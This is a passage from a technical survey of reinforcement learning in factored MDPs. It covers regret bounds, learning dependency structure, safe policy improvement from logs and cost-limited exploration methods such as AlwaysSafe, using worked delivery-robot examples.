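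The lower bound means every learning method loses at least this much on some model with the given structure. Its proof uses models that resemble a row of slot machines, where the learner must try many options to find a slightly better one. Chen and colleagues' own bound is still $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. Tian and colleagues call their bound optimal for many structures because they treat $n$ as a logarithmic factor, since it is logarithmic in the number of states. In the ring, that factor raises the number of steps from 2 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁰.

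The lower bound also depends on which arrows the graph contains. If the actions don't affect any variable's next value, the robot has nothing to gain from learning the transitions. Tian and colleagues prove their main lower bound for variables that have at least three values and are affected both by an action and by their own earlier values, directly or through a loop of other variables. They leave the general case open.

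### Learning without episodes, and the missing planner

*Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Xu and Tewari, 2020) gives a bound of about $nD\sqrt{JWN}$ for systems that never restart, where the *diameter* $D$ is the expected time to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The diameter can be misleading in a factored model. In one example, two independent counters move around a circle of four positions, and at every step each moves one place forwards or backwards. The sum of their positions always stays even or always stays odd, so half of all combinations are unreachable and the diameter is infinite, although each counter is easy to learn by itself. Xu and Tewari therefore propose a measure that adds up how much each variable alone can change the long-run value. One of their algorithms has a bound based on this measure, but the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem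 for which they know no efficient method.

Planning is a weak point of all these results, since no polynomial-time planner can solve every factored MDP. Posterior sampling runs an ordinary factored planner once per episode. Osband and Van Roy's optimistic method needs a planner that searches the whole confidence set, which is harder. Xu and Tewari avoid that search by adding actions to the estimated model. Each new action combines an old one with a choice of where to move the uncertain probability. If the estimates for a warm motor are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, with margins of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02, moving the uncertain probability to "cool" gives 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08. The extended model is still a factored MDP, and an ordinary planner that can solve the original can also solve this one.

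FMDP-BF and the two methods of Tian and colleagues need no special planner, but they run Bellman backups over every full state. For the ring, one round of backups takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so these methods save data but not computing time.

Deng, Devic and Juba (2022) avoid both problems in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions*. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time without assuming that a planner is available, provided the value function is a weighted sum of known local basis functions that suit variable elimination. This assumption is strong, because a sum with one function per machine does not match the value function exactly even for the ring of four computers.

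An approximate planner may be good enough in practice. On networks of four and seven computers, Xu and Tewari planned with a linear program that used one basis function per computer. Posterior sampling and their optimistic method both found nearly optimal policies and had lower regret than an older factored method. However, they tuned the width of the confidence sets, and the best setting replaced a constant of 18 in the proof with 0.03. This makes the main part of the margin about 25 times narrower than the theory requires, so the guarantee does not cover the version that performed well.

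### A budget for every episode

Chen and colleagues also apply their method to a stricter kind of cost limit. Each episode has a budget and ends as soon as the total cost exceeds it, so the limit applies to each episode instead of the average across episodes. The best action then depends on how much of the budget remains, so the state has to include the remaining budget.

If the robot's motor may be hot for at most five steps per trip, the remaining budget has six possible values, and the six-state model of motor and fan grows to 36 states. A flat learner would have to estimate the motor's behaviour separately for each budget level. In the factored model, the budget falls by one at each hot step and the motor behaves the same however much budget remains, so there are no new probabilities to learn. With $d$ budgets, the regret is about $\sqrt{dH|S||A|N}$ and depends only logarithmically on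 the size of the budgets. The computing time still grows with the size of each budget, and exponentially with the number of budgets.

This arrangement suits a system that can stop safely at any moment, such as a robot that can switch itself off. But the robot can still use up its budget in episode after episode while it learns.

### When the factorisation is only approximate

Real variables are rarely fully independent, but a designer may prefer to ignore weak influences. *Approximate factorisation* treats a system's transitions and rewards as if they had short parent lists, even though this is not exactly true. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) defines it by the variables chosen for each part of the transition model and of the reward. Shortening a parent list means each row is estimated from more observations, but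 it introduces a systematic error, or bias.

Suppose that half of the robot's 20 cells have a rough floor. Driving with a warm motor and the fan on makes it hot with probability 0.11 on a rough cell and 0.09 on a smooth one. The designer can pool all the observations in one row or keep a row for each cell. With $c$ observations spread evenly over the cells, the typical (root-mean-square) errors are about

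$$\text{pooled: } \sqrt{0.01^2 + \frac{0.09}{c}}, \qquad \text{separate: } \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 0.09}{c}}.$$

With 1,000 observations, the pooled estimate is off by about 0.014 and the separate estimates by about 0.042. With 100,000, the pooled estimate is off by about 0.010 and the separate ones by about 0.004. Pooling gives the smaller error up to about 17,000 observations.

For a cost limit, the bias also makes the confidence set too narrow. After 100,000 observations, a 95% interval around the pooled estimate runs from about 0.098 to 0.102, which excludes the correct figure for every cell. The designer has to widen the interval by a bound on the bias, here 0.01, and more data will not remove this extra width. The bound has to come from knowledge of the system or from a separate test. Under the earlier error bound, a bias of 0.01 allows an error of up to 12 in the expected cost over 50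 steps, so an influence that is negligible for reward may still be too large to ignore for safety.

### Improving a policy from logged data

Sometimes exploration is too risky or expensive, but years of records from an existing controller are available. *Safe policy improvement* uses such records to find a new policy that, with high probability, is not much worse than the old one. Simão (2023) develops a factored version in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, based on 2019 work with Matthijs Spaan.

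The method estimates the tables from the log and counts the observations of each row. If any row for a state and action has too few, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old policy. Everywhere else, the planner is free to choose the best policy for the estimated model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value is then no more than $\zeta$ below the old policy's, where

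$$\zeta = \frac{4\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \big(\hat V_{\text{new}} - \hat V_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $\hat V$ is a policy's value in the estimated model, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the transition probabilities may have. The method treats a row as reliable once it has

$$\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|Q|\,2^{W}}{\delta}$$

observations, where $|Q|$ is the number of rows in all the tables. The flat method has no factor of $n^2$, but its $W$ is the number of full states.

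These thresholds are very high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first term of $\zeta$ is below $V_{\max}$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0025. A row for the delivery robot's position would then need about 280 million observations, compared with 5.3 billion for each state-action pair in the flat model. In his experiments, Simão instead searched for the smallest thresholds that avoided bad policies and settled on 10 to 50 observations. The theorem doesn't cover thresholds that low, so the evidence that they are safe comes from the experiments.

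One experiment used Taxi, a simulated task with 500 states and six actions. The factored method needed 20 logged runs to improve on the old policy, while its flat counterpart needed 50. The old policy scored −25.9. With 50 runs, the flat method scored −24.4, the factored method −5.9, and a factored method without any safeguard 5.6. With only a few runs, however, the method without a safeguard produced policies worse than the old one.

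The advantage was clearest when the old policy always took the same action in a given state. On a ring of eight computers, only the factored methods found any improvement. A flat model has no information about an action that the old policy never took in a state, but a factored model can combine rows it learned in other states.

The guarantee covers a single score. To use it for a cost limit, the designer can run the method with cost as a negative reward. If the old policy's expected cost is at least $\zeta$ below the limit, the new policy meets the limit with the stated probability.

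Predictions about untried combinations also depend on the arrows being correct. If the designer left out the arrow from load to motor temperature, the method would treat driving with a parcel as thoroughly tested, even if the old controller had only driven the robot empty.

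## Learning the dependencies, and which variables matter for safety

A designer who doesn't know which arrows belong in the network can learn them from data. Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, showed how a program can learn them efficiently during one long run without resets. The designer sets a limit $k$ on the number of parents, and the program considers every set of $k$ variables for each variable and action. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, describe the program's test: a set passes if adding any other candidate set to it leaves the estimated probabilities almost unchanged.

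With $k = 2$, the delivery robot's six variables form 15 pairs. If the fan is on for half of the steps on which the robot drives with a warm motor, the pair of temperature and battery gives a 0.25 chance of a hot motor on those steps. Adding the fan splits this into 0.1 and 0.4, so the pair fails. The pair of temperature and fan passes, because adding any other variable leaves its predictions unchanged.

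Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, instead compare candidate parent sets by prediction error. They imagine a newcomer to a town with several weather forecasters, who records each forecaster's chance of rain every morning, then a 1 every evening if it rained or a 0 if it didn't. The best forecaster has the smallest average squared error. Similarly, each candidate parent set predicts the variable's next value. The program compares two sets on steps where their predictions clearly differ, and after enough of these steps it discards the set with the larger total error.

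Leaving out an arrow can increase the prediction error only slightly, even when the arrow matters. Suppose again that a warm motor turns hot with probability 0.02 if the robot is empty and 0.10 if it is loaded, and that the robot is loaded a quarter of the time. A forecaster who ignores the load always predicts 0.04 and has an average squared error of 0.0384. Taking the load into account reduces the error only to 0.0372.

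The number of candidate parent sets, $M = \binom{n}{k}$, grows quickly with the number of parents, $k$. For 40 variables, it is 780 with two parents, 9,880 with three and 658,008 with five. The bound for the 2007 method grows roughly with $M^2$ and the bound for the forecasters with $M$. Diuk and colleagues prove that no method for the general forecasting problem can improve on growth with $M$. In a simulated stock-trading task, their program earned about as much as one that knew the parents from the start. In a task with a ring of eight computers, it was slower than the program that knew the parents but much faster than the 2007 method.

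Choosing a small $k$ to save data is risky. If the load affects the motor, the motor has three parents, and with $k = 2$ the true set isn't among the candidates.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs*, don't need the limit. Their program searches for the smallest set of variables whose predictions don't change noticeably when it adds more. The search takes much less work if the designer can list the variables in order of likely relevance, for example a computer's neighbours from nearest to furthest, because the program then only has to find where to cut off the list. On a ring of eight computers, with the same table for every machine, it found the right parents in about 400 steps.

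Instead of the limit, they need a planning horizon long enough that any plan based on a model with a missing parent earns clearly less than the best possible reward. This requirement makes sense for reward but not for a cost limit. If the load affects only overheating, and overheating doesn't delay deliveries, a robot can earn the full reward without ever discovering the arrow from load to overheating. The proof also requires a very small probability of error in each comparison, but the experiments set this parameter to 0.99, which makes the margins much narrower.

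Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, still assume a limit on the number of parents but give the first bound on regret when the parents are unknown. Their program keeps every set of parents that the data haven't ruled out and plans with whichever sets could yield the most reward. To avoid making a separate plan for each combination of sets, it makes the choice of parents part of the action, so that an ordinary factored planner can solve the enlarged problem.

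This bound is larger than the earlier bound for known parents by a factor of $M\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of rows in the largest possible table. For the ring of 40 computers, this factor is about 136,000 if the action is counted as a possible parent. Whether the factor $M$ is necessary is an open question. In a test with four servers, the actual regret was close to that of a method that was given the parents.

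For costs, a program would have to choose the set of variables with the least attractive prediction among those that fit the data, because the set with the most attractive prediction may leave out the load.

### Adding one parent at a time

A *greedy* search avoids checking every possible set of parents by starting with none and repeatedly adding the variable that changes the predictions most. With 40 variables and three parents, it examines 154 sets, including those in the last round, when it finds nothing worth adding. Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues (2015), in *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics*, use this method to predict how well a new policy would do from an old policy's data.

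Greedy search can miss parents that matter only in combination. Suppose two switches control a cooling vent, which is open when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. A warm motor turns hot with probability 0.02 if the vent is open and 0.10 if it is closed.

| Switch A | Switch B | Chance that the motor turns hot |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0.10 |
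| down | up | 0.02 |
| up | down | 0.02 |
| up | up | 0.10 |

Based on switch A alone, the chance is 0.06 whether the switch is up or down, and the same is true of switch B. Neither switch improves the prediction by itself, so the search stops without adding either, however much data it has. A search over pairs would immediately find this pattern, which is called an *exclusive or*.

The failure is complete only because the switches are evenly balanced. If B is up 60% of the time, the chance is 0.068 with A up and 0.052 with A down. A greedy search could detect this difference, but it would need about 3,500 observations for each position of A, by the sample-size formula below.

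Hallak and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and suggest that many real problems roughly satisfy their conditions. Their results are encouraging for predicting average reward. In the video game Space Invaders, they treated the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as variables, without knowing whether a factored model was valid. The greedy method predicted values far better than two methods that use no model, which did no better than always predicting zero. But a cost limit may depend on a rare combination of faults, and good average predictions are weak evidence that the search has found that combination.

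### Missed arrows and false arrows

A false arrow makes a safety model larger, but the model can still represent the correct expected costs. If the program wrongly decides that the battery affects the motor, the model grows from 6 states to 30. A false arrow from the load also brings in the position and the target, for a total of 4,800 states. Each row then has fewer observations, and the resulting uncertainty may stop the designer from showing that any useful policy meets the limit. A missed arrow is worse because a policy that breaks the limit can then appear to meet it.

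Standard statistical tests guard more strongly against false arrows. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting one that does. To compare two probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of observations needed in each condition is about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Telling 0.02 from 0.10 takes about 135 observations with a load and 135 without. If the robot carries a load on a quarter of the relevant steps, it needs about 540 relevant steps. Telling 0.02 from 0.03 takes about 3,800 observations in each condition.

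With 80% power, the test misses one real arrow in five. If a safety model depends on three arrows of this strength and the program tests them separately, it finds all three 51% of the time. A designer can raise the power to 99% by collecting 315 observations per condition for the larger difference, or 223 if the designer also accepts a 20% chance of a false arrow.

A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. Suppose the motor becomes hot in 2% of 3,800 trials with a load and in 2% of 3,800 trials without. The true probabilities could still differ by about 0.0063, at 95% confidence. Under the earlier worst-case bound for small models, that allows an error of 7.7 in the expected cost over 50 steps. Reducing this possible error to 1.2 would take about 150,000 trials in each condition.

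Scores computed for a whole table can be even less sensitive. The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, sums the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the observed outcomes, then subtracts a penalty for every free parameter. Suppose the load matters only when the motor is warm and the fan is on, which happens on a tenth of the robot's driving steps. Adding the load to the table raises the sum by 0.0013 per step on average, but also adds 12 parameters. The gain exceeds the added penalty only after about 49,000 steps (4,900 of them relevant), nine times as many as the direct test needs.

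*Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks* multiplies the penalty by a factor and finds that changing this factor can make the learned network more accurate. With a factor of 0.1, the load would enter the motor's table after about 3,800 steps. A designer could use a low factor for the variables that lead to the cost and the usual factor for the others.

Another safeguard is to let the program output "I don't know". Simão and Spaan use this to extend safe policy improvement to unknown parents. The new policy copies the old one wherever the log doesn't yet contain enough data for a prediction. They prove that the guarantee still holds, provided the limit on the number of parents is correct. In the stock-trading task, a method given the parents needed about 50 logged runs to find the best policy. Learning the parents with the forecasters raised this to 200, and a flat method needed 10,000.

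These experiments used tuned parameters, so the proof doesn't cover them. On small logs, both ways of learning the parents missed many of them. The 2007 test could learn the simulated taxi task only by skipping combinations of values that never occurred in the log. Skipping them is dangerous for a cost limit, because a cautious controller may have avoided precisely the combinations that cause accidents.

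### How past behaviour creates and hides dependencies

The controller used while the data was logged can hide a real arrow or create a false one. Suppose a warm motor turns hot with probability 0.10 if the robot is loaded or climbing a ramp, and 0.02 otherwise. If the controller sends loaded robots along a flat corridor and empty ones over the ramp, the logged rate is 0.10 for both, so the load seems irrelevant. Now suppose only the ramp matters, and the controller sends loaded robots over it and empty ones along the corridor. The logged rate is then 0.10 with a load and 0.02 without, so the load seems to be the cause.

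Including the position doesn't help here, because each route appears in the log with only one kind of robot. A larger log from the same controller would have the same gap. Hallak and colleagues find a similar problem when they evaluate a new policy. Their bound on the error becomes infinite if the new policy uses combinations of parent values that the old policy never produced. They also give an example where a variable that isn't a parent predicts the outcome better than either true parent does alone, so a greedy search adds that variable first.

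In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studies how such patterns arise while an agent is still learning. In one example, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor and has to fetch a key from that end, then open a door at the right end. It observes its location and whether it has the key. Even if it moves at random, it has the key 83% of the time when it is at the door. Once it takes the best action 90% of the time, this rises to 99.9%. The agent can then ignore whether it has the key and rely on its location alone. An agent that does this tries to go through the door even if it starts there without the key.

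An *intervention* breaks this link because the experimenter sets a variable directly instead of leaving it to the policy. Placing the agent at the door, with and without the key, shows that location alone doesn't determine the reward. For the delivery robot, the designer can toss a coin before each trial to decide whether the robot carries a parcel, and send it along the same route either way. The load is then unrelated to anything else that happened before the trial, so a consistent difference in overheating must come from the load.

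Interventions can cause harm. With 135 trials in each condition, the designer should expect about 16 overheated motors. Distinguishing an overheating probability of 0.02 from one of 0.03 would require enough trials to overheat about 190. The designer also can't control some variables, such as sunshine. For these, the robot has to wait for them to vary naturally and compare steps that are otherwise alike.

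### Neural networks and camera images

Tables become impractical when variables are continuous or very numerous. Vigorito and Barto (2009) developed a method that learns factored models step by step for continuous states and actions. A neural network can also replace the tables. The designer can then test an arrow by comparing the network's predictions with and without the variable it starts from. Training usually minimises the average error, so the network may not learn a dependence that rarely matters. Random differences between training runs could easily hide the gain of 0.0013 per step from including the load. Testing the network only on steps with a warm motor and the fan on, the one case where the load matters, would make the effect ten times as large.

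A network that learns a policy directly also learns which variables to ignore. Suau finds that the training signal affects this. The signal can be each action's value or its *advantage*, which is that value minus the average value of the situations the network treats as the same. Suppose the network uses only the agent's location. Moving right at the door always has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. As the agent goes from acting randomly to taking the best action 90% of the time, the advantage of moving right falls from 0.305 to 0.006 with the key, and from −0.695 to −0.994 without it. Training on the advantage therefore gives rare failures a much larger effect than routine successes.

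In three small simulated worlds, agents that trained on advantages coped well when the experimenter forced them off their usual paths, while agents that trained on action values did badly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch of data, as many standard programs do, removed the benefit. Suau designed the study around worlds known to cause this problem and does not claim that the networks are guaranteed to find the true causes. No weighting can help with a failure that never occurs in training.

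Images also raise the problem of choosing the variables. Rosenberg and Mansour mention images as a natural case for factored models because each pixel depends only on its neighbours. This keeps the parent lists short but does little to reduce the number of variables a safety model must include. If each pixel depends on the eight around it, influence spreads by one pixel per step, and the ancestor set of any pixel in a 100 by 100 image is the whole image.

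A network can compress the image into a few variables, but these may not correspond to physical quantities. If one of them mixes the motor's temperature with the robot's position, the safety model has to include both. A network that learns to reproduce the image may also leave out small details. A warning light of nine pixels makes up less than 0.1% of such an image, so omitting it hardly affects the average error.

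When a robot has separate sensors, the designer can treat each as a candidate predictor and use data to choose among them. Diuk and colleagues apply their forecasters to a robot that must learn whether surface colour, surface texture or an infrared reading best predicts how it will move. This works only if at least one candidate provides the information needed for the prediction.

### Hazards the robot cannot control

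A designer can simplify a model by keeping only the variables the agent can affect. This removes distractions such as trees moving outside a window. Suau describes a 2022 method by Corcoll and Vicente that separates the effects of an agent's actions from those of outside factors. In a factored model, the designer can find the controllable variables by following the arrows forwards from the actions. The search for the ancestor set follows the arrows backwards from the cost, and it can find a very different set of variables.

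The delivery robot cannot control its fan, which cuts out and restarts at random, so an abstraction that keeps only controllable variables would drop it. But when the robot drives, a warm motor turns hot with probability 0.1 if the fan is on and 0.4 if it is off. Suppose the fan is equally likely to be on or off, and resting never makes a warm motor hot. If the robot can see the fan and drives only when it is on, it drives half the time with an overall risk of 0.05 per step. If it ignores the fan, it faces a risk of 0.25 whenever it drives, so it can drive only a fifth of the time for the same overall risk.

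A hazard that no action can reduce may still count towards the cost limit. If a leaking roof adds 0.5 to the expected cost of every policy, the planner can leave the leak out when comparing policies, but it has to lower the limit by 0.5.

### Asking people which changes matter

People have to decide what counts as a cost, though data can show what influences it. A robot that delivers parcels efficiently might scratch a floor or leave a security door open because nobody mentioned these things. Asking people about every variable would take too long. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cite a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh for choosing which questions to ask in factored MDPs. The method uses *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Here the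 shortfall is the reward the robot loses by not knowing the remaining answers, not its losses during learning.

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes. The shortest is worth 10 but leaves a laboratory door open. Another is worth 8 but leaves tracks on a carpet. The longest is worth 3 and changes nothing. The robot may ask one question, and it must avoid unapproved changes.

- If it asks about the door and the answer is yes, it earns 10 and loses nothing. If the answer is no, it takes the long route for 3, although the carpet route might have been acceptable. The largest possible loss is 8 − 3 = 5.
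- If it asks about the carpet and the answer is yes, it earns 8 and may lose 2. If the answer is no, it earns 3, although the door might have been acceptable. The largest possible loss is 10 − 3 = 7.

The robot should therefore ask about the door. The factored model keeps the list of questions short, because the robot doesn't need to ask about variables that no worthwhile plan changes. If it can ask two questions, it should choose them together. When the best plan requires both opening a gate and moving a box, permission for only one is useless, so a robot that chooses questions one at a time may never ask about either.

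A "no" answer also changes the safety model. If the laboratory door must stay closed, the designer can add a cost for leaving it open, and the search for the ancestor set must start from both the door and the motor. Whether the door stays closed may depend on the robot's position, which the model of motor and fan left out.

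## Learning by trial without exceeding the cost limit

A robot that learns by trial has to act before it has learned how likely each outcome is. In a simulator it can exceed the cost limit any number of times, but on a real system the limit applies from the first episode. Its cost predictions are least accurate for the actions it has tried least.

### How an optimistic learner breaks the limit

Efroni and colleagues adapt optimism to cost limits in an algorithm called OptCMDP. Before each episode, it builds a confidence set of models from the data so far. It then chooses a policy and a model from that set to maximize the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. For each cost it uses the lower end of the confidence interval, so it predicts no cost for an action that the robot has never tried.

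Knowing the costs doesn't solve the problem, as the earlier example from Simão and colleagues with two random situations shows. In the first of two steps, a reward of 1 is placed at random on either the action that costs 1, with probability $p = 0.9$, or the free action. The agent then sees where the reward is and chooses an action. The model has six states, because there are three stages (start, choice and end) and two places for the reward. The limit on expected cost is 0.1.

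The best safe policy earns 0.2. It takes the free action whenever that earns the reward, and otherwise takes the costly action with probability 0.1/0.9 = 0.111.

Suppose the learner's estimate of $p$ is 0.9, which is correct, with a margin of 0.1, so the confidence set runs from 0.8 to 1. The optimistic choice is 0.8, because a lower $p$ means the reward is free more often. The learner then takes the costly action with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and predicts an expected cost of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.3. The true expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which is above the limit, and the true expected reward is 0.2125.

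More data narrow the margin, but the overruns add up. If the margin after $k$ episodes is $1/\sqrt{k}$, the excess cost totals about 24 over 10,000 episodes, and four times as many episodes roughly double it. The theorem for OptCMDP allows this kind of growth, but with high probability the total excess grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The average excess per episode therefore tends to zero, though the total can keep growing.

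This total counts only the excess, so an episode below the limit can't offset one above it. Efroni and colleagues also give faster algorithms that replace the limit with an adjustable penalty, but their guarantee for these algorithms allows such offsetting. With a limit of 0.1, a learner that alternated between policies with expected costs of 0 and 0.2 would have no excess by that weaker measure.

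### The linear program in AlwaysSafe

Simão and colleagues aim to prevent all overruns, so they assume that their algorithm, AlwaysSafe, starts with an exact safety model, such as the one that the ancestor set gives. The algorithm has no other information about the transitions and has to learn the rewards. In the example, the safety model has three states (start, choice and end) and records that the costly action costs 1. The model does not contain $p$, because the place of the reward has no effect on cost.

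Before each episode, AlwaysSafe solves a linear program with three sets of unknowns. As before, $y_t(s,a)$ is the probability of being in full state $s$ at step $t$ and taking action $a$. The second set, $x_t(s,a,s')$, also specifies the next state. The third, $z_t(\bar s,a)$, is the occupancy measure of the small model, whose states are $\bar s$. The program maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward,

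$$\sum_{t,s,a} y_t(s,a)\,\big(\hat R(s,a) + e_R(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is the average reward observed so far and $e_R$ is its margin of error. The constraints on the full model are

$$\big|x_t(s,a,s') - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, y_t(s,a)\big| \le e_P(s,a,s')\, y_t(s,a),$$

$$\sum_{s'} x_t(s,a,s') = y_t(s,a), \qquad \sum_a y_t(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} x_{t-1}(s',a',s) \ \text{ for } t \ge 2,$$

and $y_1$ must match the starting distribution. These constraints let the program choose the transition probabilities, within the margins $e_P$, along with the policy. Choosing them directly would multiply one unknown by another, and the program would no longer be linear. The joint probability $x$ avoids this, and dividing $x$ by $y$ afterwards gives the transition probabilities that the program chose.

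The cost limit $d$ applies only to the small model, with its known costs $\bar C$ and probabilities $\bar P$:

$$z_t(\bar s, a) = \sum_{s:\,\phi(s) = \bar s} y_t(s,a), \qquad \sum_{t,\bar s,a} z_t(\bar s,a)\,\bar C(\bar s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a z_t(\bar s,a) = \sum_{\bar s',a'} \bar P(\bar s \mid \bar s',a')\, z_{t-1}(\bar s',a') \ \text{ for } t \ge 2.$$

The equation for $z$ links the two models by summing over the full states that the abstraction $\phi$ merges. The last line prevents the optimistic program from using favorable probabilities for the part of the system that affects safety. It would be redundant if the full model were known.

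### Four policies from one program

The solution gives two policies directly. The *abstract policy* comes from $z$ and depends only on the variables in the safety model. The *ground policy* comes from $y$ and can use every variable.

In the example, with $p$ between 0.8 and 1, the abstract policy takes the costly action with probability 0.1 regardless of where the reward is. This wastes some of its allowance, because the action sometimes earns nothing, but the policy's cost is exactly 0.1. The ground policy is the earlier optimistic policy, which has a cost of 0.1125. The limit on $z$ doesn't prevent this higher cost, because the program computes $z$ from a $y$ that assumes $p = 0.8$.

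Simão and colleagues therefore test the ground policy before using it. With the policy fixed, a further linear program finds the model in the confidence set that gives it the highest cost. If that cost is within the limit, the agent follows the ground policy. Otherwise, it follows the abstract one. In the example, the worst case is $p = 1$, where the ground policy costs 0.125, so it fails. It will fail however much data the agent collects, because its cost equals the limit at the lowest $p$ in the range and exceeds it at every higher value. The test is also stricter than necessary because it omits the constraint that ties $z$ to the known probabilities of the small model, so the worst case may include safety behaviour that the designer has already ruled out.

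The fourth policy comes from lowering the limit until the ground policy passes. The program starts with the full limit $d$ and multiplies it by a factor $\beta$, initially 1. After each failed test it updates

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha\,\frac{\text{worst-case cost} - d}{d}$$

and solves the main program again with the limit $\beta d$. If the program has no solution, the agent uses the abstract policy. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, the internal limit in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.0875, then to 0.0828 and 0.0811, and approaches 0.08. (It gets there only in the limit, so the test needs a tiny tolerance.) At 0.08, the policy takes the costly action with probability 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, and only when that earns the reward.

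| Policy, with $p$ between 0.8 and 1 | True expected cost | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| best safe policy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| abstract | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| ground | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
| ground, with a tightened limit | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The tightened policy improves as the range narrows. With a margin of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it earns 0.1989.

Simão and colleagues prove that the abstract policy meets the cost limit no matter how uncertain the rest of the full model is. They also prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the tested and tightened policies meet the limit in every episode, because these policies are safe whenever the true model is in the confidence set.

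They prove nothing about the reward lost while learning. They conjecture that OptCMDP's bound on this loss also applies to the ground policy, which makes the same assumptions, but the ground policy is the one that can break the limit. Only experiments support the claim that the tightened policy reaches the best safe reward. In his dissertation, Simão again asks how to reduce the loss without giving up the safety guarantee, still assuming that the safety model is given.

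### Three small experiments

Simão and colleagues ran each variant 100 times on three tasks. The smallest is the three-state problem, in which every move costs 1 and earns a reward equal to the number of the current state. The agent may make an average of three moves in six steps. OptCMDP earned more than the best safe policy by exceeding this limit. The ground policy matched the best safe policy's reward and stayed within the limit, although no theorem guarantees this. The abstract and tested policies were safe but earned less. The tightened policy began cautiously and reached the best safe policy's reward without exceeding the limit.

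In the harder six-state example, with $p = 0.9$, the ground policy exceeded the limit, and the tested policy never switched away from the abstract one. A version with a fixed internal limit of 0.09 switched after about 500 episodes. By the calculation above, it can pass the test once the margin is below 0.047. It then earns about 0.195, falling towards 0.19 as the margin shrinks further. Only the tightened policy reached 0.2 without exceeding the limit.

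The third task was the grid beside a cliff, with four rows of six cells. Its safety model drops no variable, so AlwaysSafe only had to learn the rewards. OptCMDP had to learn everything and exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe never exceeded it and also lost less reward, because cells near the cliff both incur cost and are bad for reward. This comparison mostly shows the benefit of being given the model.

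The experiments leave two gaps. According to the supplement, Simão and colleagues used narrower margins than the theory requires, and these margins don't depend on $\delta$. The theorem for the tested and tightened policies therefore doesn't cover the runs in which those policies did well, though the argument for the abstract policy still applies. The safety models in all three tasks are also deterministic, so knowing them exactly means knowing what each action does and costs, not knowing exact probabilities.

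### How realistic is an exact safety model?

Simão and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that nobody should deploy a learning agent without thoroughly understanding what makes it unsafe. They add that without that knowledge the agent would have to explore at random, which is unacceptable where safety matters.

This is a good argument for needing some prior knowledge, but engineers can understand a hazard thoroughly without knowing its exact probabilities. The designer of the delivery robot may be certain that overheating depends on the motor and the fan, but have only a rough idea of the 84 probabilities in the safety model.

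Suppose the safety model for the two-state motor introduced at the start gives a probability of 0.4 that driving heats a cool motor. A cost limit of 0.1 then allows the robot to drive a hot motor on the last step with probability 0.25. If the true figure is 0.5, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which exceeds the limit. The mistake would show up in the robot's own data, but AlwaysSafe does not use them to correct the safety model. Once the confidence intervals for the full model exclude 0.4, the linear program either avoids driving a cool motor or has no solution. If there is no solution, the tightening procedure switches to the abstract policy, which depends on the incorrect 0.4.

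Simão and colleagues believe that AlwaysSafe would still help when the designer knows only part of the safety model, but they leave approximate models to future work. One way to handle an approximate model is to lower the cost limit by the earlier bound on model error, though the lowered limit may be impossible to meet.

Computation is a separate obstacle because the linear program still covers every full state, even though the small model limits what the designer has to know. For the delivery robot and a horizon of 50, the program has 24,000 × 6 × 24,000 × 50, or about 170 billion, unknowns $x_t(s,a,s')$. Efroni and colleagues have a variant of OptCMDP that plans with the estimated probabilities and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It would reduce this to 7.2 million unknowns, but its regret bound has a larger constant. AlwaysSafe also estimates a separate transition row for each full state,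 so it needs more data than it would with a factored model.

### What later methods ask of the designer

Later work relaxes one or both of these requirements. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) replaces the written safety model with an environment where the agent can practise. Other researchers use a *shield*, a program that restricts the agent's actions to keep the risk acceptable. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) computes a shield from a known safety model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes one from samples. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates its shield while the agent learns.

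| Method | What the designer must supply | Proven guarantee | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
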